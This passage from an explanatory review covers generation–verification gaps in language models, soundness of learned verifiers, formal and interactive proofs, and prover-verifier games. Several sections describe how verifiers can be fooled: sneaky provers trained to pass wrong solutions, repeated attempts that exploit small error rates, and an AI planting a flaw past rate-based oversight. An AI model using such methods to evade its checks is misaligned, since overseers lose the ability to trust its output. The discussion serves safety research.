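Song and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. They suggest that most models have probably seen people check mathematics in their training text, but not Sudoku grids. A small model then has to reason through the Sudoku check, which it can't do reliably even when the prompt spells out the rules. GPT-4's failure on Blocksworld plans in disguised words also fits this explanation. But Song and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly post hoc, and they did not measure how often either kind of check appears in the training text.

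Accumulated slips are a poor alternative explanation for a gap near zero. A model that often raised false alarms over the 12 groups would reject most grids, but it would raise them for correct and wrong grids alike. As long as it detected some real repetitions, the grids it accepted would still be correct more often than the rest. A gap near zero means that the model detected few of the real errors, or that its false alarms occurred mainly on correct grids.

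A more basic objection is that NP-hardness has no bearing on grids of a fixed size. A program could solve any of these puzzles by comparing it with the 288 correctly completed 4×4 grids. Song and colleagues call the difference between solving and checking exponential, but nobody has proved this even for large grids. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that a short check is easy for a language model, but it does not contradict any prediction of complexity theory.

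Some of the gap on school mathematics may come from the model discarding unfinished or badly formatted replies, because the verification prompt tells it to reject any solution that lacks the phrase "The answer is". The model could also solve the problem again, as described above. The experiment does not separate these possibilities from a real check of each step.

The gap also depends on how the verdict is read out. When Qwen-1.5 14B wrote a justification and then a verdict, its gap on school mathematics was 1.8 points. When the researchers instead kept the fifth of its answers with the highest probability of "Correct" according to the model, the gap was −5.6 points.

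A model can reach the correct verdict even when it makes a mistake in checking, as a Sudoku example from Song and colleagues shows. The last row of the proposed grid is 1, 2, 4, 4, but the model misreads it as 1, 2, 4, 3 and passes it. The final verdict, "Incorrect", is right only because the model finds repetitions elsewhere in the grid.

### Rejecting an assignment without naming the broken clause

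Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about familiarity by giving a model as much practice at judging as at answering. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI with five GPT-3-style models. They expected models to find flaws in their own answers because recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them, and compared this to P ⊆ NP. That inclusion would hold even if P equalled NP, so it cannot support their expectation. The relevant hypothesis, which they name in an appendix, is that NP is larger than P.

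One of their tasks was 3-SAT. A formula in their paper has nine variables, so there are only 512 possible assignments, and the objection about fixed sizes applies here as well. The other tasks with exact answers were adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a passage. For each task, the researchers trained a model in two rounds:

- The model first learned from 100,000 problems with correct answers supplied by a program.
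- They then added 100,000 examples of judging whether an answer was flawed, half of them with wrong answers, and 50,000 examples of naming a flaw. For 3-SAT, the flaw was a clause that the assignment did not satisfy.

The second round used answers from the model trained in the first, so the model learned to judge the kinds of mistakes it made.

To compare the skills, Saunders and colleagues had the model produce two answers and choose between them. If a single answer is right half the time, choosing at random leaves accuracy at 50%, while a perfect judge raises it to 75%. In one version, the model chose the answer it considered less likely to be flawed. In the other, it wrote a criticism of each answer, and a program counted each valid criticism against the answer it addressed.

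Both methods beat a single answer on every task, except when a model could not do the task at all. The verdicts therefore added information when models had equal practice at answering and judging. The exception fits the formula for the gap, because no judge can help if both answers are always wrong. The network that ranked Hamiltonian cycles could not write any either, but every pair it ranked included a correct route.

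On 3-SAT, choosing by verdict worked better than choosing by criticism, even though the scoring favoured the criticisms. A program with the right answers checked the criticisms, whereas nothing corrected the verdicts. The models could often tell which assignment was wrong without being able to name a clause it broke. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by criticism worked better, which Saunders and colleagues suspected was due to the scoring advantage.

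A program that checks an assignment could never show this pattern, because it rejects only after finding a broken clause, which it can then report. The network outputs a single probability that can combine weak evidence from many clauses. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to one of three clauses being broken, with each equally likely, and would then name the right one only 30% of the time. Alternatively, it might have learned what wrong assignments tend to look like without evaluating any clause. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be an imperfect version of the real check.

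The models showed the same difference on a more open-ended task, writing summaries of a text that focus on a given topic, which people then judged. Larger models wrote more useful criticisms, but the advantage of verdicts over criticisms stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues noted that a model might guess how good a summary was by recognizing a particular person's writing style. Formulas generated by a program have no such style.

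### Comparing verdicts with answers directly

Some newer studies compare the accuracy of answers with the accuracy of verdicts instead of measuring the gain from filtering. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used recent olympiad problems, most of which called for a proof or other open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 of them. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. The experts graded 58% of the steps as correct.

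Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model's verdicts agreed with the experts more often than its steps were correct. Pandit and colleagues took this as a sign that verifying a solution tends to be easier than writing it, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

However, a verifier can easily score above the solve rate. A verifier that marks every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate without any checking. If it catches one mistake without rejecting any correct steps, its verification rate is higher. On a solution with no correct steps, random guessing beats the solve rate by 50 percentage points on average.

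This matters because the weaker verifiers failed by approving most wrong steps. Judging by the published scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only 10% of wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% and caught 44%. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% over the steps of all three models, so its advantage at checking cannot come from approving everything. Its balanced accuracy fell to 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step in a solution or state that there was none.

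A strong solver's mistakes can also be harder to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, while all three models caught the largest share in Claude's. Song and colleagues found the same on school mathematics, where the gap shrank as the generator improved and the verifier stayed fixed. So as a model gets better at solving problems, its own answers become harder for it to check.

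In a test with shorter answers, a model did almost equally well at producing answers and judging them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. It answered about 52% of them correctly when it had to write its own answer. When it instead saw proposed answers one at a time, it accepted the right one and rejected every wrong one on about 50% of the problems.

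The second score is much stricter than a score for single verdicts. With four proposed answers per problem, a model whose verdicts were each right 84% of the time would pass only half of the problems. The same verdicts can therefore make checking look easier than answering if researchers score each one separately, or about as hard if they score them all together.

The model also passed partly different problems in the two versions, even though its averages were similar. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement between the two results with Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and obtained 0.43. This implies that the model passed one version and failed the other on more than a quarter of the problems. On these figures, it answered about 15% of problems correctly but failed to recognize the correct answer, which should almost never happen if checking is simply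 an easier form of answering.

A model can also do well at judging answers because the wrong options look different from the right one, an advantage it loses when it has to produce an answer itself. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning where guessing would give 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

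When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged free-form answers to two knowledge tests without a reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were false acceptances. GPT-4 erred in the opposite direction when it checked graph colourings.

### Facts seen rarely and often

A gap between judging and producing answers can appear even when there is nothing to compute. A model relies on memory both to name the capital of France and to judge whether Paris is the capital. Judging doesn't follow a shorter procedure, and the question comes with no certificate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how such gaps arise and distinguished them from gaps in computational tasks and in matters of taste.

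The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open-weight models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. The training contained no questions. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to supply the missing part of each fact and to judge correct and incorrect versions of it.

Every model learned to judge the facts before it could supply them. For a time, a model could recognize the right cure far better than chance but almost never named it. With more training, naming usually caught up with recognition, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, kept a gap between the two throughout. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed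 it.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to supply the invented facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. The gap between the two abilities could therefore reopen after it had closed.

In another experiment, they replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained only on the new one. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but when judging answers they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text never stated that the old fact was false, so the models weren't taught to reject it. A verifier like this accepts every correct answer but also accepts outdated ones.

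Whether a model can supply or judge a fact therefore depends on how much it was trained on that fact. With very little training, it can do neither. With somewhat more, it can judge the fact but not supply it, and with enough it can do both. The gap between judging and supplying is small or absent in the first and last cases, although the model is useless in the first and reliable in the last.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which presumably appear in training text with different frequency. Models could both supply and judge share prices, which get the most coverage, for earlier years than they could basketball scores. They never became fully able to do both for lottery numbers. The researchers could not count how often each fact occurred in the training text,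 so the role of exposure is less certain here than in the experiment with invented facts.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the correct score in 70% of cases and only the incorrect one in 2.4%. It accepts both in about 10% of cases and neither in 18%.

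These findings seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions and found a gap close to zero for every model. They had expected this, reasoning that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so judging adds little. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close.

That can't be true of all the facts, since the best of these models, Qwen-2 72B, answered only 41% of the questions correctly. But the average gap could also be zero if the model knew some facts very well and others not at all. Its 128 answers to each question would then be either all right or all wrong, so filtering them would change nothing.

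A model like that could be an excellent judge of its own trivia answers. It might accept every answer about a fact it had learned and reject every answer about one it hadn't, which would help users decide which answers to trust. Its generation–verification gap would still be zero, because the gap measures only how well a model chooses among different answers to the same question.

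## Rejecting every false certificate, or only the typical ones

A verifier that is usually right can still fail when someone searches for a wrong answer that it accepts. "Easy to check" can also mean that the check stays reliable however hard anyone searches for such an answer. The definition of NP requires this, since the verifier must reject every string offered for a no-instance, even if the sender has read the verifier's code. Researchers, however, measure a learned verifier's error rate as an average over a sample of candidates.

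Suppose a learned verifier wrongly accepts 1% of wrong candidates and receives 500 of them, each with an independent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

The probability of accepting at least one wrong candidate reaches one half after 69 candidates. To keep it below 1% over 500 attempts, the verifier could accept only about one wrong candidate in 50,000. Adding a second verifier with the same error rate would reduce the probability over 500 attempts from 99.3% to 4.9% if the two made independent mistakes, but models trained on similar text may well miss the same flaws.

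A searcher who learns from the verdicts can do better than independent guessing. For example, four vertices with an edge between every two need four colours. A verifier that checks only five of the six edges rejects 75 of the 81 ways to give each vertex one of three colours, so it is right on 93% of random colourings. But anyone who works out which edge it skips can always find a colouring that it wrongly accepts.

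### What soundness costs in examples

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many examples a learner needs for each kind of guarantee. In the paper's setting, a solution is a series of steps. A verifier reads the problem and the steps so far, decides whether the latest step is legitimate, and accepts the solution if it approves every step. The learner knows a set H of possible verifiers, assumed to include the correct one, and has to find a verifier that behaves like it.

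For the weaker guarantee, the learner receives random solutions, each labelled as correct or marked at its first faulty step. It must produce a verifier that errs on only a small share of new solutions from the same source. The earlier formula from learning theory also applies here, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of H. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible verifiers, about 7,400 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

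This guarantee doesn't hold for retries. If a verifier marks a model's fifth step as wrong, the model will probably change that step and try again. Because of the verifier's feedback, the new solution comes from a different source than the training examples.

A "trustable" verifier has a stronger guarantee, in which only the problems are random. On nearly all problems, it must reject every faulty solution, whatever its source. It must also accept all or most of the solutions a trusted reference solver would give. A legitimate solution counts as faulty if the reference solver would never produce it.

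If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the stronger guarantee needs no more examples than the weaker one. If the number of possible steps is finite, the learner can make its own wrong examples by following a correct solution up to some point and then taking any other step.

Some problems have many correct solutions, and the learner may see only one, chosen at random, for each problem. Balcan and colleagues proved that in this setting, for some sets H of possible verifiers, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of H. If such a set contains 2¹⁰⁰ verifiers, the learner needs more than 10²⁹ examples.

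Their proof uses a single problem whose possible solutions fall into equal groups. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, and every solution in one unknown group is faulty. After 250 correct examples, at least 750 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept some from about 250 of these unseen groups, so it has a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty solution. The weaker guarantee is trivial to meet here, because a verifier that accepts everything is right on 99.9% of random solutions.

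### Learning the colouring rules from correct colourings

Balcan and colleagues also give a method that never accepts a faulty solution. It keeps every verifier in H that accepts all the examples seen so far, and accepts a new solution only if all of these verifiers do. The right verifier is always among them, so the method rejects every solution that the right verifier would reject. Its only mistakes are to reject correct solutions, and it makes fewer of them as it sees more examples.

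For some sets of verifiers, such as the colouring check for a fixed graph, this takes few examples. Suppose the learner knows the five vertices used earlier but not the edges. Each possible verifier has a list of pairs that must not share a colour, and with ten pairs there are 2¹⁰ such lists. At first the learner has to enforce all ten rules, which no colouring with three colours can satisfy, so it rejects everything.

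The first example makes A red, B green, C blue, D red and E green. A and D share a colour, as do B and E, so the learner drops those two rules. It now accepts 6 of the 18 correct colourings. In the second example, D is green and E is blue instead, which removes the rules for B–D and C–E. Only the rules for the six real edges remain, so the learner accepts all 18 correct colourings, and it has not accepted a wrong one at any stage.

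The method works because its designer already knew that the rules concern pairs of vertices with the same colour. A neural network has no such list of rules to cross out. Nobody can go through all the networks that fit the training data to see whether they agree, or be sure that at least one of them is right on every input.

Soundness can also make checking as hard as solving if the verifier has to judge unfinished work. Balcan and colleagues consider formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, where each step of a solution sets one variable. If a verifier reliably rejects the first step that departs from that assignment, anyone can use it to solve the formula by proposing "true" for each variable in turn and switching to "false" after a rejection. For 50 variables, this takes at most 100 questions. So if such formulas have no fast solver, they have no fast verifier of this kind either,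 although a complete assignment is still easy to check.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step it can't confirm is correct. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how this caution affects the number of mistakes a verifier makes when it learns as it works. The verifier judges solutions one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and learns the correct verdict after each. For each limit the designer sets on false acceptances, the paper proves exactly how few total mistakes are possible.

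Allowing one more false acceptance can prevent an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. In the example of the 1,000 groups above, a verifier that is allowed no false acceptances has to reject the first solution it sees from each group, which can mean 999 false rejections. If it is allowed one, it can accept everything until it accepts a faulty solution, and from then on reject only solutions from that group.

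The balance matters when a model works step by step with a verifier, because the model builds on any wrong step the verifier accepts. Suppose a model gets each step right 10% of the time and a solution has ten steps. Without a verifier, it produces a correct solution once in ten billion attempts. With a perfect verifier, it can retry each step until it gets that step right, and it needs about 100 single-step attempts in total.

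Suppose 10% of proposed steps are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Each accepted step is then correct with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%, and all ten steps of a solution are correct only 42% of the time. *Verify to Amplify* proves the general result that the verifier's false acceptance rate limits how often the combined system gives a wrong solution, while its false rejection rate affects how often the system gives no solution.

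The source of the training examples also affects soundness. The learned verifier can train on recordings of a model working with an expert verifier, or it can make its own decisions during training and have the expert correct them. The paper constructs a case in which training on recordings leads to many more false acceptances than training on corrections, with the same number of examples. When the learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct solution in this case, the model turns to solutions that hardly ever appear in the recordings, and one of these has a hidden error.

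### Why testing cannot establish soundness

Even if training did produce a perfect verifier, testing could not prove it. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved that, for every function a given transformer design can compute, the number of test inputs needed to show that a network computes it everywhere can be exponential in the input's length if the network might be slightly larger than necessary. One extra attention head in the last layer and six extra numbers in each position's vector are enough.

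The proof constructs a large family of networks, each of which is correct except on inputs containing one particular pattern. The extra head detects that pattern and forces a fixed output. No two of these networks fail on the same input, so each test can expose at most one of them. With patterns of t bits there are 2ᵗ such networks, so ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ tests.

A graph with 17 vertices and three colours, written as a table of bits, gives an input of 187 bits. If the pattern covers the whole input, there are 2¹⁸⁷ tests, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶. Tolerating a small error rate makes testing feasible, but even a rate of one in a billion would mean about 2 × 10⁴⁷ wrong verdicts. If a verifier makes no mistake on 500 random wrong candidates, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it accepts fewer than about 0.6% of such candidates.

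The theorem assumes an idealized form of attention and concerns what tests can rule out, not what training is likely to produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained transformers to recognize correct binary additions, supervising the intermediate steps. Some networks that had made no errors in extensive checks still made mistakes on a large new test set, and different networks often failed on different inputs.

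The limit applies only to tests that treat the verifier as a black box. A person can read the for-loop's code and see that it visits every edge, without running it on 2¹⁸⁷ inputs. There is no comparable way to read a large transformer yet.

### Training a model to give checkable answers

One response is to make the answers easier to check instead of relying entirely on a better verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used school mathematics problems with known answers to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check.

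Training alternated between two networks over several rounds. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover, a larger model, was then trained in two roles, set by its prompt. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier rated the same way. The next round's verifier trained on a mixture that included these solutions, so it learned from errors that earlier verifiers had missed.

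Training with a sneaky prover includes a search for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues call a verifier sound if it rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family. This condition is weaker than the one in NP but stronger than doing well on a fixed sample. They proved that an idealized version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when a perfectly complete and sound arrangement exists. However, the proof allows the prover to be any function, and training real networks is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

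In the experiments, the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers, and these provers took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps once the initial round was over. With a thousandth, some attacks still worked until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks were far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

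Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Poorly chosen training settings might also explain this.

The method also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became so strange that the contractors judged them less accurately. In the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that the same training can also produce a better deceiver, but this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

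Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver itself. Their own version of the earlier game reached only 22.3%.

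Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the original game may have done badly because its prover had no space to reason before writing the proof. Since the translator keeps the solver's answers, both right and wrong, users still depend on a learned verifier to reject the wrong ones.

### Formal proofs and other certificates for programs

The alternative is to let a program make the final decision. In mathematics, this means writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program checks every step. "This statement has a proof of at most m symbols" is a claim of the kind found in NP, and the formal proof is its certificate. (Lean also allows a step to call for a long calculation, so some short proofs take a long time to check.)

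OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on 24 November 2026, is a recent example. The conjecture is about travelling along the edges of polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, any corner can be reached from any other along at most three edges. As Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the conjecture was that the number of edges needed grows at most polynomially with the number of dimensions and sides. Kalai led an online collaboration on the problem in 2010.

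In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. As an optimization researcher, she had the background to judge the argument, but she did not need to use it. Her belief also did not depend on how the AI system found the proof or whether the system is generally reliable.

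The certificate here is the proof, because the polyhedron is too large to check directly. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. No computer could store the coordinates of a single corner, let alone search for the longest route. By contrast, known counterexamples to the original Hirsch conjecture, which set a much tighter limit, have as few as 20 dimensions, and a program can check them directly.

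OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics shows why such a check matters. In October 2026, only some of the papers had formal proofs, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Programs can also check certificates outside pure mathematics. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes certificates that a machine or other moving system is stable or safe. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of a central point and must never enter a circular danger zone some distance away. Simulation can't cover every path because there are infinitely many starting points. The model proposed the function 1 − x² − y², where x and y give the position relative to the central point.

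This function is positive throughout the starting area and negative throughout the danger zone, so any path between them has to cross the circle where it is zero. On that circle, the motion always increases the function, so it carries any path back inwards. Automatic solvers proved the conditions on the two areas and a limit on the controls, but could not settle the condition on the circle within 30 seconds. The language model then proved it in Lean on its third attempt. Overall, the system found verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems.

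Cao and colleagues had to prevent the model from passing the check without proving the right thing. The model may write only the body of a proof, while the theorem and definitions stay fixed. The software rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or adds new axioms. Someone still has to make sure that the fixed theorem expresses what the user wants, because a correct proof about the wrong danger zone would pass.

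### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a program can still check them by asking questions. An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a fast verifier that uses random numbers. If the claim is true, some prover can convince the verifier with high probability. If it is false, no prover has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier.

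The standard example is showing that two graphs are different even if one ignores the names of their vertices. If they are the same, a matching of the vertices proves it. No general short certificate is known for the opposite claim. The verifier can test it as follows:

1. It secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. It shuffles the names of the vertices and sends the result to the prover.
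3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

For example, one graph might be a path through four vertices and the other a star, with one vertex joined to the other three. Shuffling the names doesn't hide the vertex with three edges, so the prover can always tell which graph the verifier picked. If the two graphs are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 24 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

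This small error differs from a learned verifier's 1% because it comes from the verifier's coin tosses, not from a flaw that someone could find and exploit. If a dishonest prover repeated the whole test 500 times, with fresh coin tosses each time, its chance of passing even once would be about 0.003%.

Interaction can also prove how many satisfying assignments a formula has through a method called sum-check. The formula "x or y", for example, has three. Written as arithmetic with 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes x + y − xy. Adding the values for y = 0 and y = 1 gives x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3.

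A prover that falsely claims four satisfying assignments has to replace x + 1 with an expression whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, such as the constant 2. The verifier then picks a random number for x from a huge range and compares the two expressions. The constant 2 equals x + 1 only at x = 1, so the verifier will almost certainly catch the false claim. For longer formulas, the verifier repeats this check one variable at a time. The same method can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, by showing that the count is zero, even though no short certificate for this is known in general.

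Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every yes/no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. This includes deciding whether a graph needs more than three colours. However, the prover may have to do an exponential amount of work.

MERLIN-BENCH, Shu and colleagues' benchmark, measures how often AI agents can act as the prover. It has 100 tasks: 36 require an ordinary certificate, 40 an interactive proof, and 24 a proof for a practical checking tool such as Lean. Each agent could write and run code, but had one attempt and ten minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks some of the agents completed.

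| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Practical tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

All the claims in the interactive tasks were true, so the scores measure only how often true claims were accepted. Mathematical proofs already limit the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in eight million for every interactive task. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, which lowers the scores.

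Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. GPT-5.6-Terra made practical errors, such as sending a badly formed message or losing track of the exchange, in 45% of the interactive tasks, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Advice on the procedure raised Terra's score on these tasks from 9 to 14, and hints about the structure of each problem raised it to 22. Sol also relied heavily on tools. On 18 of the certificate tasks, it succeeded 12 times with them and twice without.

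The interactive format alone does not provide the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used language models as both prover and verifier. Its formula bounds the probability that a false claim survives T rounds at qᵀ, where q is the chance of surviving one round. But if the verifier lacks the knowledge to see a particular flaw, q is close to 1 and more rounds hardly help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance.

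*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a safer combination, called self-proving models, in which a trained model must convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier. The verifier must be sound against every prover, but the model only has to succeed on typical questions. When the model fails, users don't get an answer, but they aren't led to accept a false one.

### Overseeing AI by judging its output

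Many plans for controlling advanced AI assume that people, or weaker AI systems they trust, can judge work they could not have done. On the hopeful reading, the results above support this assumption. A program can accept a proof from an untrusted system, and interactive proofs extend this to claims without short certificates. Where no program can judge the answer, training against a sneaky prover makes a learned verifier harder to fool and honest answers easier for people to check.

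Overseers also don't have to use a resource-intensive check every time. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) combines a weak verifier, which uses few resources, with a strong one, such as a human expert. The method accepts answers that the weak verifier scores highly, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the strong verifier. It also sends the strong verifier a few randomly chosen answers with high or low scores, and adjusts its cut-offs according to the results. This keeps both false acceptances and false rejections near chosen rates, whatever questions arrive and however poor the weak verifier is.

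A sceptic would first point out that these are rates. With a target of 1%, about five of every 500 wrong answers still get through, and an AI system trying to plant a harmful flaw needs only one. The method also treats the expert's verdict as correct by definition, so it doesn't protect against flaws the expert would miss, which were the kind that worried Wentworth in his exchange with Christiano.

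Training can create the same problem without any intent to deceive. If developers reward a model for answers that a learned verifier accepts, training becomes a search for answers that pass, and some will pass only because the verifier makes mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could correct their verifier in each round because they knew the right answers to the problems. Developers don't have such answers for work that people cannot evaluate themselves.

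The hopeful reading is well supported where someone can state exactly what the output must satisfy and a program can check it, as in much of mathematics and some software and engineering. The sceptical reading better fits most other work, including research advice, business plans and code whose requirements nobody has fully written down. Learned verifiers can still catch many ordinary mistakes there, but a low error rate on a test set is weak evidence that they will be reliable against a system that can make many attempts or target what they overlook.
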